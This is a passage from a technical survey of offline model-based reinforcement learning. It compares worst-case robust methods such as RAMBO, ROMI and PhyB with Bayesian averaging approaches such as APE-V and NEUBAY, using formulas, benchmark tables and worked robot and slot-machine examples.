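A rectangular set can also combine worst cases that contradict each other. Suppose the robot has to push off firmly in five of the ten steps and slide a foot along the ground in the other five. On a slippery floor, a push-off succeeds 92% of the time and a slide 98% of the time. On a rough floor, the figures are reversed. A rectangular adversary makes the floor slippery for every push-off and rough for every slide, so the chance of success is again 43%. If the whole floor must have the same friction, the chance is 0.92⁵ × 0.98⁵ = 60% whether it is slippery or rough, almost exactly the original estimate.

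Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, proposed a tractable way to link errors. They write every next-state distribution as a fixed mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors, and let the adversary choose each factor independently. If two states depend on the same factor, their errors are linked. In their experiments, the resulting policy had a better return than a policy based on a set that was rectangular across states, both in the worst case and under the estimated model.

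They describe their set as less conservative, but Grand-Clément's later notes show that the links can't explain the improvement. When rewards don't depend on the next state, as in the 2018 paper, a fixed policy has the same worst-case return under the factor set as under the smallest fully rectangular set that contains it. The adversary lowers the return by making each factor lead to low-value states, and the worst choice of a factor is the same for every state that uses it, so there is no conflict like the one between push-offs and slides. The improvement must come from which errors the two sets allowed in the first place. When rewards do depend on the next state, the links can matter, but the problem becomes NP-hard again, even with a single factor.

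The worst case can also depend on whether the uncertainty set includes models between the plausible ones. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, left and right, one of which leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. If the set contains only the models "left is good" and "right is good", an agent with memory can try one option at random and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.99, its worst-case return is 49.3, compared with 24.9 for an agent without memory, which can do no better than choose at random every time.

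If the set also includes every mixture of the two models, the adversary can pick the mixture in which each door leads to the reward half the time, which makes remembering earlier results useless. The best guaranteed return then falls to 24.9 for both agents. If someone knows that one door is always good, adding these mixtures halves the guarantee for no benefit.

### Percentile objectives and EPOpt

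A simpler way to be less conservative is to give the very worst models less influence. Suppose an ensemble contains five models, and policy A returns 10 in four of them and 0 in the fifth, while policy B returns 6 in all five. Policy B is better if each policy is judged by its average return over its worst one or two models, but policy A is better if the average covers three or more.

| Average return over | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
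|---|---|---|---|
| The worst model | 0 | 6 | B |
| The worst two | 5 | 6 | B |
| The worst three | 6.7 | 6 | A |
| The worst four | 7.5 | 6 | A |
| All five | 8 | 6 | A |

Economists use the term "conditional value at risk" for the average over a chosen share of outcomes, counted from the worst. The table runs from the worst-case objective at the top to the ordinary average at the bottom. Which share to use is a matter of judgement.

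A percentile objective might instead maximise the return that a policy reaches in at least 80% of the models, which is 10 for A and 6 for B. Unlike the average over the worst share, this score doesn't depend on how bad the returns are in the remaining 20%. If A returned −1,000 in the fifth model, its score would still be 10. Goyal and Grand-Clement mention that Delage and Mannor applied a percentile objective to uncertain transitions and rewards in 2010.

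Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2017) applied the average over the worst share of outcomes to deep reinforcement learning with EPOpt. The method runs each rollout in a simulator with randomly drawn physical properties, such as the robot's mass or the floor's friction, then updates the policy using only the fraction ε of rollouts with the lowest returns. Setting ε = 1 gives ordinary training on a varied set of simulators, while ε = 0.1 discards nine rollouts out of ten, so training needs many more rollouts. On Hopper, policies trained with a single body mass tended to fail at other masses, while EPOpt's policies worked over a wide range.

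EPOpt ranks rollouts rather than models, so in a random environment the worst tenth will include rollouts that scored poorly only by chance. The policy may then become cautious about bad luck as well as model error.

Applying this to a learned ensemble is more seriously flawed because the ensemble's members can share an error such as the knee glide, whereas EPOpt's simulators differ in properties that someone deliberately varied. Taking the minimum over an ensemble protects only against the models it contains.

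### RAMBO: training the model to be pessimistic

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, search for a bad model by training one. Their uncertainty set, which they take from theoretical work by Uehara and Sun, contains every model T̂ for which

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat T_{\mathrm{MLE}}(\cdot\,|\,s,a),\,\hat T(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\big)^2\Big]\le\xi .$$

𝒟 is the dataset, T̂_MLE is the model that ordinary training produces, and TV is the total variation distance. The number ξ limits how much T̂ may differ from T̂_MLE on average over the recorded states and actions.

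If ξ is 0.0001, the adversary can make the model off by 1% everywhere in the data, by 10% on one transition in a hundred, or completely wrong on one in ten thousand. The constraint doesn't apply outside the dataset, so the adversary can make the model predict that the knee glide ends in a fall, even if every member of the original ensemble predicted success.

#### The guarantee against covered policies

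With high probability, the true environment belongs to this set, so a policy's worst-case return is a lower bound on its real return. Uehara and Sun also compare the best worst-case policy, π̂, with any other policy π\*. With probability at least 1 − η,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c\,\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{E+\frac{\ln(c'/\eta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of recorded transitions, c and c′ are constants, and E depends on ξ and on how rich the class of models is.

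The coefficient C measures coverage by comparing how wrong a model can be about the states and actions that π\* visits with how wrong it is on the data. C is at most the largest ratio between how often π\* visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the dataset. If a fast gait spends 1% of its time in a posture that makes up 0.01% of the data, C may be as high as 100, which makes the bound ten times looser than under perfect coverage. If the posture never occurs in the data, C may be infinite, and the theorem then gives no guarantee relative to that gait.

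The proof follows the one for MOPO, with the worst-case return in place of the penalised return. If the data cover π\*, no model in the set can underestimate its return by much. Unlike MOPO's guarantee, which depends on an estimate of the model's uncertainty, this one depends only on the data and the class of models.

The bound is still too loose to be useful as a number, since the factor 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The theorem also assumes that the class of models includes the true environment and that the game is solved exactly, neither of which holds for a neural network in practice. It does show that this kind of caution loses little return relative to policies that the data cover well. For the slot machine whose dataset contains only pulls of arm 0, it guarantees only a result about as good as arm 0.

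#### The adversarial gradient

The budget ξ covers the whole dataset, so an error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. The set is therefore not rectangular, and the robust update can't solve the problem. RAMBO instead alternates between improving the policy and making the model less favourable to it. To do this, it needs to know how the policy's value V in the model changes with the network's weights φ:

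$$\nabla_\phi V=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\,|\,s,a)\Big].$$

The average is over rollouts of the current policy in the current model. The first bracket compares how well a simulated step turned out with how well the agent expected it to. Suppose a stride has a Q-value of 50. If the model draws an outcome worth 56, a step down this gradient makes that outcome less likely, whereas it would make a drawn outcome worth 44 more likely. Standard policy-gradient methods use the same formula to make good actions more likely.

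On its own, this would ruin the model everywhere. RAMBO therefore adds the ordinary training loss and minimises

$$\lambda V-\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\,|\,s,a)\big].$$

Here λ is the adversarial weight, not the penalty weight of earlier methods. When λ is small, the second term keeps the model accurate on recorded transitions. On other transitions, only the first term directly affects the model.

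The rest of the method is the offline version of the MBPO loop, with rollouts of two or five steps and a policy that starts by imitating the recorded actions, except that RAMBO keeps changing the model. After every 1,000 updates to the Q-values and the policy, it makes 1,000 updates to the model with the combined loss, and repeats this cycle about 2,000 times.

In a small example, actions range from −1 to 1, but the dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. An ordinary model extrapolates and predicts that an action near 1 is best, so the agent picks it. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, the model still fits the data but predicts poor outcomes for every action outside the dataset's range. The agent then picks 0.3, the best action the dataset covers.

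RAMBO becomes pessimistic gradually, whereas COMBO lowers the values of unfamiliar actions from the start. Rigter and colleagues compared the two on a problem in which the data cover four separate ranges of actions, the best of which is worth 1.5 on average. COMBO quickly lowered the Q-values in the gaps between the ranges, so the policy could get stuck at a local maximum. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41. However, RAMBO may need more training because it starts out optimistic.

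#### Where the adversary helps

RAMBO's scores on the twelve D4RL datasets for the three standard robots add up to 826.2, compared with 694.4 without the adversarial updates. This comparison favours the adversary, because Rigter and colleagues tried three settings for each dataset, including λ = 0, and reported the best. On four of the twelve datasets, the best setting for the full method was λ = 0, which turns off the adversarial updates.

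Their results for the individual settings allow a fairer comparison. The table shows average normalised scores from five training runs, all with five-step rollouts.

| Dataset | No adversary (λ = 0) | Adversary (λ = 0.0003) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| Hopper medium | 47.5 | 92.8 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 36.7 | 93.5 |
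| Hopper medium-expert | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 86.9 | 76.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 85.0 | 62.1 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 50.8 | 31.7 |

The adversary raised the average score by 36 points on Hopper and hardly changed it on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d it lowered the average by 17 points, although scores there vary a lot between runs.

The loss on Walker2d may come from unstable value learning as well as caution. Rigter and colleagues added the average Q-value at the end of training to its variance over the last 100 rounds. On Walker2d medium-replay, this sum was 259 without the adversary and 4.3 million with it, which suggests instability. With five-step rollouts, errors at edge-of-reach states could contribute to this, and RAMBO does not correct them directly.

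### When the adversary gets out of control

An adversarial weight of 0.0003 is very small. Rigter and colleagues had warned that too high a weight can make training unstable and the Q-values extremely negative. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* tests this systematically by running RAMBO with five weights on nine D4RL datasets.

Raising λ from 0 to 0.0003 or 0.005 made almost no difference to the scores or Q-values. At 0.05, the Q-values diverged to very large negative numbers and performance collapsed. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05, and on seven of them at 0.1. There was therefore hardly any usable range of λ between having no effect and making training fail.

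The first half of this finding conflicts with the table above, in which a weight of 0.0003 nearly doubled the score on Hopper medium. The 2026 experiments used a different implementation of RAMBO and half as many policy updates, and either difference could explain the conflict. It is therefore still unclear how much the adversary contributes at its usual weight. Both papers report that a large weight is dangerous.

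The paper offers two explanations. First, RAMBO fixes λ, although in theory λ should adjust during training until the model has used up the budget ξ. With λ fixed, the model isn't constrained to a particular uncertainty set. Second, the gradient draws the model towards regions where the value drops sharply.

These effects can reinforce each other. When the model predicts worse outcomes, the Q-values fall, and the model's next updates use these lower Q-values to find even worse outcomes. RAMBO's model also predicts rewards, with no built-in limit on how low they can go. The result is runaway underestimation, the opposite of the runaway overestimation at edge-of-reach states. Comparing the Q-values with their theoretical minimum can reveal it.

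### ROMI: a limit on how bad the next state can be

The same paper proposes a replacement called ROMI. RAMBO's adversary can choose any next state outside the data, however terrible. ROMI takes the next state s′ of each *recorded* transition and considers only states within a distance ξ of it. (ξ is now a distance between states, and no longer a budget for the whole dataset.) It samples ten of these nearby states, finds the one with the lowest value, and trains the model to predict a state of about that value:

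$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\Big(\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat T(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V(\hat s')\big]-\min_{i}V(\tilde s'_i)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the s̃′ᵢ are the sampled states. If the robot landed upright, ROMI might train the model to predict a landing with a slight wobble, but not a fall. A larger ξ allows a worse wobble.

Very different postures can have the same value, so a model trained only to match values could predict the wrong posture, and its next prediction would then start from that wrong posture. ROMI therefore trains the model with the ordinary loss but gives each recorded transition a weight between 0.5 and 2. A separate network learns which weights bring the model's predictions closest to the pessimistic values. In tests on two datasets, training on the values alone made the model's predictions less accurate and the policies worse.

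#### A weaker guarantee

The paper derives its rule from an uncertainty set based on the Wasserstein distance, and states that the worst case over this set equals the worst case over nearby next states. This is true only if ξ limits every displacement, but the paper's set limits only the average displacement. Suppose the robot lands one metre from a cliff edge, where it would lose 100 points, and ξ is half a metre. No state within half a metre of the landing point is dangerous. But an adversary with an average limit can move half of the landings by a metre and leave the rest in place, for an expected loss of 50 points. ROMI's rule is therefore less pessimistic than the worst case over the set it starts from.

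ROMI also gives up the strict lower bound. Let ε₁ be the largest difference, along the model's rollouts, between the value of the predicted next state and the pessimistic target. The paper shows that a learned Q-value can exceed the true one by up to γε₁/(1−γ), which is 99ε₁ at γ = 0.99. ROMI applies its pessimism only to recorded transitions and relies on the network to generalise it to other transitions. It may therefore do little about the knee glide, which is far from anything in the data and is where RAMBO's adversary has the most freedom.

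#### What it achieves

In exchange, ROMI is much easier to control. Training never collapsed on the two datasets used to test values of ξ from 0.01 to 10. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, each increase in ξ clearly lowered the Q-values, as intended. ROMI scored a total of 953.5 on the twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 804.1 for RAMBO, and 472.2 on nine NeoRL datasets, compared with 382.8. The biggest D4RL improvement was on Walker2d medium-expert, from 73.7 to 113.3. Each round of training took about a quarter longer.

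The comparison doesn't isolate the new training rule. ROMI assumes that the reward function is known, so its model can't make rewards worse, whereas the original RAMBO lets the adversary change them. The researchers also chose ξ separately for each dataset, based on final performance.

On D4RL, the chosen ξ was 0.01 for all four Walker2d datasets and 1.0 for three of the four Hopper datasets. Similarly, RAMBO's best settings used no adversary on three of the four Walker2d datasets but used one on every Hopper dataset. Both results suggest that Hopper benefits from more caution than Walker2d. On NeoRL, however, the best ξ for Walker2d was 1.0 on the low-quality data and 0.01 on the rest, so the right degree of caution depends on the data as well as the robot.

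### Making a trained policy robust afterwards

RAMBO and ROMI build caution into training, and ROMI's ξ can't change once training starts. With a rectangular uncertainty set, one can instead start from an existing policy. Grand-Clément shows that for a fixed policy, the adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. It has the same states, its actions are the permitted transition probabilities, and its reward is minus the agent's. Standard methods can solve it to find the policy's worst-case value in every state. Each sweep through the states shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce it a hundredfold.

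The agent can then improve the policy without collecting more data. In each state, it switches to the action with the best combination of immediate reward and worst-case future value. With a rectangular set, this never lowers the worst-case value in any state, and alternating between evaluating and improving the policy leads to the one with the highest worst-case value. A trained runner might keep its long stride on a familiar track and switch to a shuffle on gravel, where it has little data.

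These results apply to problems with finitely many states. A robot with continuous joint angles would need a neural network to approximate the worst-case values, and the guarantee would no longer hold exactly. Caution can also lower the score even when the policy is made robust afterwards. In the earlier example, switching from the stride to the shuffle loses 1 point if the stride's estimated success rate of 95% is right, and gains 2 points if the true rate is 92%.

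## Averaging over plausible models, and when that beats caution

A worst-case objective scores a policy by its return under the least favourable model, however implausible that model is. The Bayesian alternative maximises the policy's average return across models, weighting each by its plausibility. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as treating unseen actions as uncertain rather than inherently bad. If some models predict that a longer stride works and others that it fails, the walking robot can try the stride and go back to its shuffle if the stride fails. The policy needs memory to do this, and much of the possible benefit comes from that memory.

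### Average return as the objective

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, start from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible environment M before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior P(M | 𝒟), which favours the environments that make the dataset 𝒟 likely. The objective is the average return over the posterior:

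$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{M\sim P(M\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M.

If the posterior over models is correct, a policy's average return across models drawn from it equals the policy's expected real return. This holds for every policy, including the one with the highest average, so there is no winner's curse. In practice, an ensemble of networks approximates the posterior, and the policy can still exploit the ensemble's errors.

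Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the objective with a drive across a city. Most of the recorded trips use the main roads, and a few use a side street that may be faster. Suppose the main roads take 30 minutes, while the side street is equally likely to be clear, taking 10 minutes, or jammed, taking 90. Always taking the side street averages 50 minutes, so the main roads are better. But a driver who notices the jam after 5 minutes and turns back needs 40 minutes if the street is jammed and 10 if it is clear, an average of 25. A driver minimizing the worst-case time would still take the main roads, because 30 minutes is less than 40.

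### Why the policy needs a memory

In a known environment, the best policy needs only the current state, but an agent that doesn't know its environment can also use earlier transitions as evidence about it. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In each episode, the agent acts in an environment drawn from the posterior, without knowing which one. The real environment is fixed, and the random draw only represents the agent's uncertainty about it.

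The agent can keep a weight b(M) for each environment and update it after every step:

$$b'(M)\;\propto\;b(M)\;p_M(r,s'\mid s,a),$$

where p_M is the probability, or probability density, that M assigns to the reward and next state that the agent has just observed. Suppose one of five equally weighted models predicts the knee glide. The robot goes down on its knee and starts to topple. If the glide model gave this outcome a density of 0.01 and the others gave it 0.8, the glide model's weight falls from 20% to 0.3%. The current state and these weights are all that an optimal policy needs.

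Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent without memory can do far worse than one with it. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor whose exit is n steps away, at the left or right end with equal probability, and each step gives a reward of −1. An agent with memory walks to one end and turns round if there is no exit, which takes n or 3n steps, 2n on average. An agent without memory can't tell whether it has already visited one end, so it has to move partly at random and needs at least about n²/2 steps on average, however cautious it is. For n = 50, that is 100 steps with memory and at least about 1,250 without.

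They also tested this in a simulated room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. A small photograph indicates which one, with an aeroplane standing for one door and a ship for another. The test photographs are new, so the agent sometimes misreads them. A memoryless policy then pushes against the same locked door until its 50 steps run out. An agent with memory tries another door. It often escaped even when only one of its five value estimates was right about the photograph. It also learned to try nearby doors before more likely ones further away.

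A cautious agent that subtracted the disagreement between its value estimates from their average did worse than an agent with a single estimate, and it tended to stand still. Suppose one estimate gives going right a value of 10 and going up a value of 0, another gives the reverse, and both give standing still a value of 4. Each direction averages 5 with a standard deviation of 5, so it scores 0 after the penalty. Standing still scores 4, so the agent doesn't move.

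The method in these experiments, APE-V, weights an ensemble of Q-functions instead of dynamics models. A Q-function loses weight when its values fit badly with the rewards and states that the agent observes. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V succeeded 79% of the time on mazes it had never seen, compared with 75% for a cautious version. After training on 200 mazes, the rates were 31% and 23%. The gains on D4RL were small, such as a score of 69.1 compared with 67.5 on HalfCheetah medium. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that these datasets rarely leave the agent with several distinct hypotheses to choose between.

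### Testing the arm that nobody tried

On the two-armed slot machine from earlier, a large penalty keeps the agent on arm 0, the only arm in the data, which pays out half the time. Ni and colleagues trained another agent, with a memory, on the ensemble of reward models without a penalty. They then gave it 100 pulls on machines where arm 1 paid out between 1% and 99% of the time. The agent learned to test arm 1 briefly before committing to an arm. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when arm 1 was worse, but far more when arm 1 was much better.

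We can see why from an agent that pulls arm 1 ten times, then stays with it if it paid out at least six times and otherwise switches to arm 0 for the remaining 90 pulls. The table gives the expected number of payouts in 100 pulls.

| Arm 1 pays out | Always arm 0 | Always arm 1 | Test arm 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 50 | 1 | 45.1 |
| 30% | 50 | 30 | 47.1 |
| 55% | 50 | 55 | 52.8 |
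| 70% | 50 | 70 | 67.3 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 | 99.0 |
| Average | 50 | 51 | 62.3 |

If the five machines are equally likely, an averaging agent without memory always pulls arm 1. It averages one more payout than the cautious agent but does terribly on the first machine. An agent that tests the arm first loses about five payouts at most if the arm is bad, and benefits for the rest of the episode if it is good. The benefit shrinks in shorter episodes, and testing is useless when there is only one pull. The agent also remembers only the current episode, so it has to repeat the test in each new one.

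The experiment works because the reward models' predictions for arm 1 vary widely, but that variation comes only from their random initial weights and the way networks extrapolate. If every model had predicted a payout rate of 30%, the averaging agent would not have tried arm 1. Ghosh and colleagues expect no advantage over the main road if the dataset contains no trips through side streets. Without data, the prior determines whether the agent runs a test, and nobody deliberately chooses an ensemble's prior.

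### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues scaled this approach up to simulated robots in a method called NEUBAY.

1. Train 128 dynamics models on the dataset and keep the 100 with the lowest validation error.
2. Pick a point in a recorded trajectory and give the policy everything that happened up to that point.
3. Draw one model and run the policy in it until the episode ends or the ensemble disagreement exceeds the threshold.
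4. Update the policy and its Q-values on both the recorded and the simulated part of the sequence, without any penalty for uncertainty.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

In NEUBAY, the policy and the Q-function are recurrent networks that condense the history into a running summary. The policy learns directly how to respond to the history, without calculating the weights b(M).

Drawing a new model at every step, as MBPO does, would make the policy's memory nearly useless, as if the friction of the floor kept changing. Keeping one model for the whole rollout lets the policy learn to try something, watch the result and adjust, but it also brings back the danger that Kurutach and colleagues found in this scheme. If one model in five allows the knee glide, the policy may learn to attempt it and get up when it fails. If falling ends the episode, the policy can't adjust, but it will still attempt the glide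 if the return in that one model is high enough.

A bigger ensemble limits this danger, because a single faulty model has 1% of the weight among 100 models instead of 20% among five. Ni and colleagues give a different reason for using 100 models. They argue that a small ensemble approximates the posterior poorly and that long rollouts amplify the inaccuracy. The table shows average normalised scores with ensembles of different sizes and with a memoryless policy.

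| Benchmark | 100 models | 20 models | 5 models | 100 models, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, three robots | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 1.3 |

The Adroit and AntMaze averages leave out datasets with scores near zero. Reducing the ensemble to five models lowered scores by 14 points on D4RL and 5 on NeoRL, although the researchers had tuned the other settings for 100 models. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found no single ensemble size that was best across datasets when using penalties. Training the extra models is practical. On one HalfCheetah dataset, training 128 models took 6 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 1.2 hours for eight.

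Memory helped less. It added about 4 points on D4RL, and on NeoRL the policy without memory did slightly better. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' suspicion that such datasets leave few distinct hypotheses. Memory helped more on AntMaze, but the goal's exact position varies there and the robot can't see it, so memory might help even with a perfect dynamics model. On D4RL, shortening the rollouts hurt performance far more than removing the memory or shrinking the ensemble.

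### What pessimism guarantees

The usual theoretical argument for caution is the one behind MOPO's guarantee. Suppose a slot machine has several arms, and the true payout of each arm i lies within bᵢ of its estimate. A pessimistic rule picks the arm with the highest estimate minus bᵢ. That arm's true payout falls short of the best arm's by at most twice the best arm's b, however uncertain the other arms are. If the best arm pays 0.8 and its b is 0.05, the rule picks an arm that pays at least 0.7. If its b is 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is −0.2, which adds no information when payouts can't be negative.

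Jin, Yang and Wang extended this to sequential problems in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). The shortfall of their pessimistic method depends only on the uncertainty that the data leave about the states and actions the optimal policy would visit. If the data cover these well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K trajectories. Standard guarantees for methods without pessimism require data that cover every candidate policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism lets the learned policy compete with any single policy that the data cover well. RAMBO has a guarantee of this kind.

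These results are of little use when the data cover no good policy. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) shows that a pessimistic method's shortfall then stays constant however much data of the same kind it receives, because more pulls of arm 0, for example, give no information about arm 1.

A cautious person could minimise the worst-case regret instead of maximising the worst-case return. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and what the best choice would have given. Suppose arm 0 gives a reward of exactly 0.5 and arm 1 gives somewhere between 0.1 and 1. Arm 0 has the higher worst-case return (0.5 compared with 0.1), but arm 1 has the lower worst-case regret (0.4 compared with 0.5). *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives a similar example in which the two goals lead to different arms.

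#### Is pessimism the best rule in the worst case?

Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules do about equally well in the worst case, as Xiao and colleagues showed for slot machines. Their rules pick the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where μ̂ᵢ is the average payout of arm i over the nᵢ pulls in the dataset. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 trusts the averages. Suppose arm 0 averaged 0.50 over 900 pulls and arm 1 averaged 0.55 over 25. With α = −1 the scores are 0.47 and 0.35, so the rule picks arm 0. With α = 0 or α = 1 it picks arm 1.

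Every α in a wide range around zero is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule can make the largest regret over all environments much smaller. That regret is roughly 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of pulls of the least-tried arm. This arm limits every rule because it may have looked much better or worse than it is.

Xiao and colleagues did find a criterion that favours pessimism. It divides the regret in each environment by how hard it would be to estimate the best arm's payout if you already knew which arm was best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The optimistic rule and the one that trusts the averages have no such limit. But under this criterion a rule receives little penalty for missing the best arm when that arm has little data, so anyone worried about excessive caution has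 no particular reason to accept the weighting.

Under Xiao and colleagues' rules, the agent also commits to one arm in advance. An agent that can test an arm and then switch faces an easier problem, and their results don't show which policy is best for it.

### NEUBAY's theorem

Ni and colleagues support averaging with a theorem that compares coverage under the two objectives. The error of a model m at a given state and action is its total variation distance from the real environment. For a policy π, f(m) is the average squared error over π's rollouts in m, and g(m) is the average squared error on the dataset. The robust coverage ratio C_rob(π) is the largest value of f(m)/g(m) over all models in the uncertainty set. The Bayesian ratio C_Bayes(π) is the posterior average of f divided by the posterior average of g.

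C_Bayes can't exceed C_rob, and may be much smaller. Suppose one model, with 90% of the posterior weight, has f = g = 0.01. Another, with the remaining 10%, is perfect on the dataset but wrong elsewhere, with f = 0.25 and g = 0. The robust ratio is infinite because the second model has g = 0, while the Bayesian ratio is (0.009 + 0.025)/0.009, or about 3.8.

Let π_B be the policy with the highest average return, π_R the policy with the highest worst-case return, and π\* the best policy in reality. The theorem is that, with probability at least δ₀,

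$$J(\pi_B)-J(\pi_R)\;>\;\frac{8\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathfrak M|/\delta_0)}{n}}\;\Big(\sqrt{C_{\text{rob}}(\pi_R)}-\sqrt{\max\{C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi^*),\,C_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi_B)\}}\Big).$$

Here r_max is the largest possible size of a reward, n is the size of the dataset and |𝔐| is the number of models in the uncertainty set. The theorem assumes that this set is finite, that γ is above ½ and that the posterior gives the real environment some weight. It is an existence result. Ni and colleagues construct one case, a two-armed slot machine with two candidate models and δ₀ = 1/8, and don't claim that the inequality holds for every dataset.

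The inequality favours averaging only if the expression in large brackets is positive, which requires the cautious policy to have worse coverage than both the best policy and the averaging one. Cautious policies tend to stay close to the data, so their coverage is more likely to be better. When the dataset contains only pulls of arm 0, an agent that always pulls arm 0 matches the behaviour policy, and its ratio is 1. Policies that pull arm 1 have a much larger ratio, even after averaging, because the models are accurate on arm 0 and often badly wrong about arm 1. The right-hand side is then negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage for averaging, although the experiment found a clear one in this case. The experiment and Ghosh and colleagues' corridor are better evidence than the theorem for averaging with a memory.

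### When testing is a bad idea

A driver who finds a side street jammed can turn back, but some mistakes, such as a robot breaking its leg, can't be undone. In medicine or industrial control, trying an uncertain action may be unacceptable however much the agent would learn from it. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY only where the agent is allowed to adapt while in use, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

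In principle, the average objective already discourages irreversible mistakes, because a robot that has fallen earns no more reward in the models that predict the fall. But when a Hopper episode ends early, the objective counts only the reward lost over the remaining steps, not what it would cost to repair a real machine.

Averaging can also favor an action that is disastrous in a few models. Suppose a stride adds 10 to the return in 99 models out of 100 and subtracts 500 in the last one. It raises the average return by 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, so maximizing the average favors it. That may be a bad choice for someone who owns a single expensive prototype. A worst-case objective would rule out the stride, and so would averaging over only the worst tenth of the models, where the stride lowers the return by 41 on average.

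An ensemble is a crude posterior. Its members start with equal weights, however plausible they are, and they can all share an error. The policy's memory helps only if at least one model behaves roughly like the real environment, because evidence can't raise the weight of a model that isn't in the ensemble. If every model predicts that the knee glide will work, the policy never practises recovering from a failed one. When the real robot starts to topple, the history matches nothing from training, and the recurrent network's response may be arbitrary. Ni and colleagues suspect that poor posteriors explain why NEUBAY does worse on datasets with narrow coverage.

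### Methods that average but keep some pessimism

Most methods inspired by the Bayesian approach still include some caution, as Ni and colleagues point out. MAPLE trains a policy with memory on an ensemble, but it subtracts an uncertainty penalty and keeps rollouts to 20 steps or fewer. CBOP uses the posterior to combine value estimates from rollouts of different lengths, then lowers the combined estimate where it is uncertain. BA-MCTS plans by searching through possible futures and also applies a penalty. Even APE-V trains its Q-functions on the lowest of several estimates, so its D4RL results compare pessimism plus adaptation with pessimism alone. MoDAP has no penalty, but it keeps adjusting the models during policy training so that they stay diverse.

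Lin and colleagues combine the two principles in a single formula. Their method, PhyB, estimates the value of the next state under each of N models, keeps the k lowest estimates q₁, …, q_k, and averages them with weights

$$\alpha_i\;\propto\;e^{-q_i/\lambda},$$

where λ is a temperature that sets how strongly the average favours the lowest estimates. Suppose five models give values of 40, 90, 95, 100 and 300, the last from a model that permits the knee glide. With k = 3, PhyB discards the 100 and the 300. With λ = 50, the remaining weights are 0.59, 0.22 and 0.20, and the result is about 62. The worst-case value is 40, and the plain average of all five is 125.

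Lin and colleagues regard the pure worst case, k = 1, as over-conservative. They prove that raising k with N fixed never lowers the Q-values, and that raising N with k fixed never raises them on average. So one can predict the direction in which each change will move the Q-values, which isn't true of changes to RAMBO's adversarial weight.

However, PhyB's policy cannot adapt because it has no memory. PhyB also picks the lowest estimates separately for each state and action, so its estimates can be based on a slippery floor at one step and a rough one at the next, as with a rectangular adversary.

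Its guarantee is weaker than it looks, too. Lin and colleagues describe PhyB's estimated return as a strict lower bound on the real return if the ensemble contains the true dynamics. But their theorem still allows the estimate to be too high by

$$\frac{\lambda\,\gamma\,\ln k}{1-\gamma},$$

which for γ = 0.99 and the values in the example is about 5,400, far more than any of the estimates. The term becomes negligible only when k = 1 or λ is very small, and PhyB then takes something close to the minimum.

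## Recognising over-caution and setting its degree

Each guard has a setting that controls how cautious it is, such as MOPO's penalty weight λ, ROMI's distance ξ or the number of low estimates that PhyB keeps. A practitioner can't tell from a poor score in the real environment alone whether to raise or lower that caution. The policy may be exploiting errors in the model, the Q-values may have diverged at edge-of-reach states, or the agent may be too cautious to use what the model got right. The table lists signs that distinguish these failures for a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward.

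| Sign | Model exploitation | Runaway Q-values | Over-conservatism | Needs the real environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in the model, without the penalty | far above the real return | close to the real return, both usually low | close to the real return | yes |
| Q-values compared with the rewards the model produces | consistent | far above, often beyond the theoretical maximum | below, because of the penalty | no |
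| Q-values compared with the policy's real return | far above | far above | below | yes |
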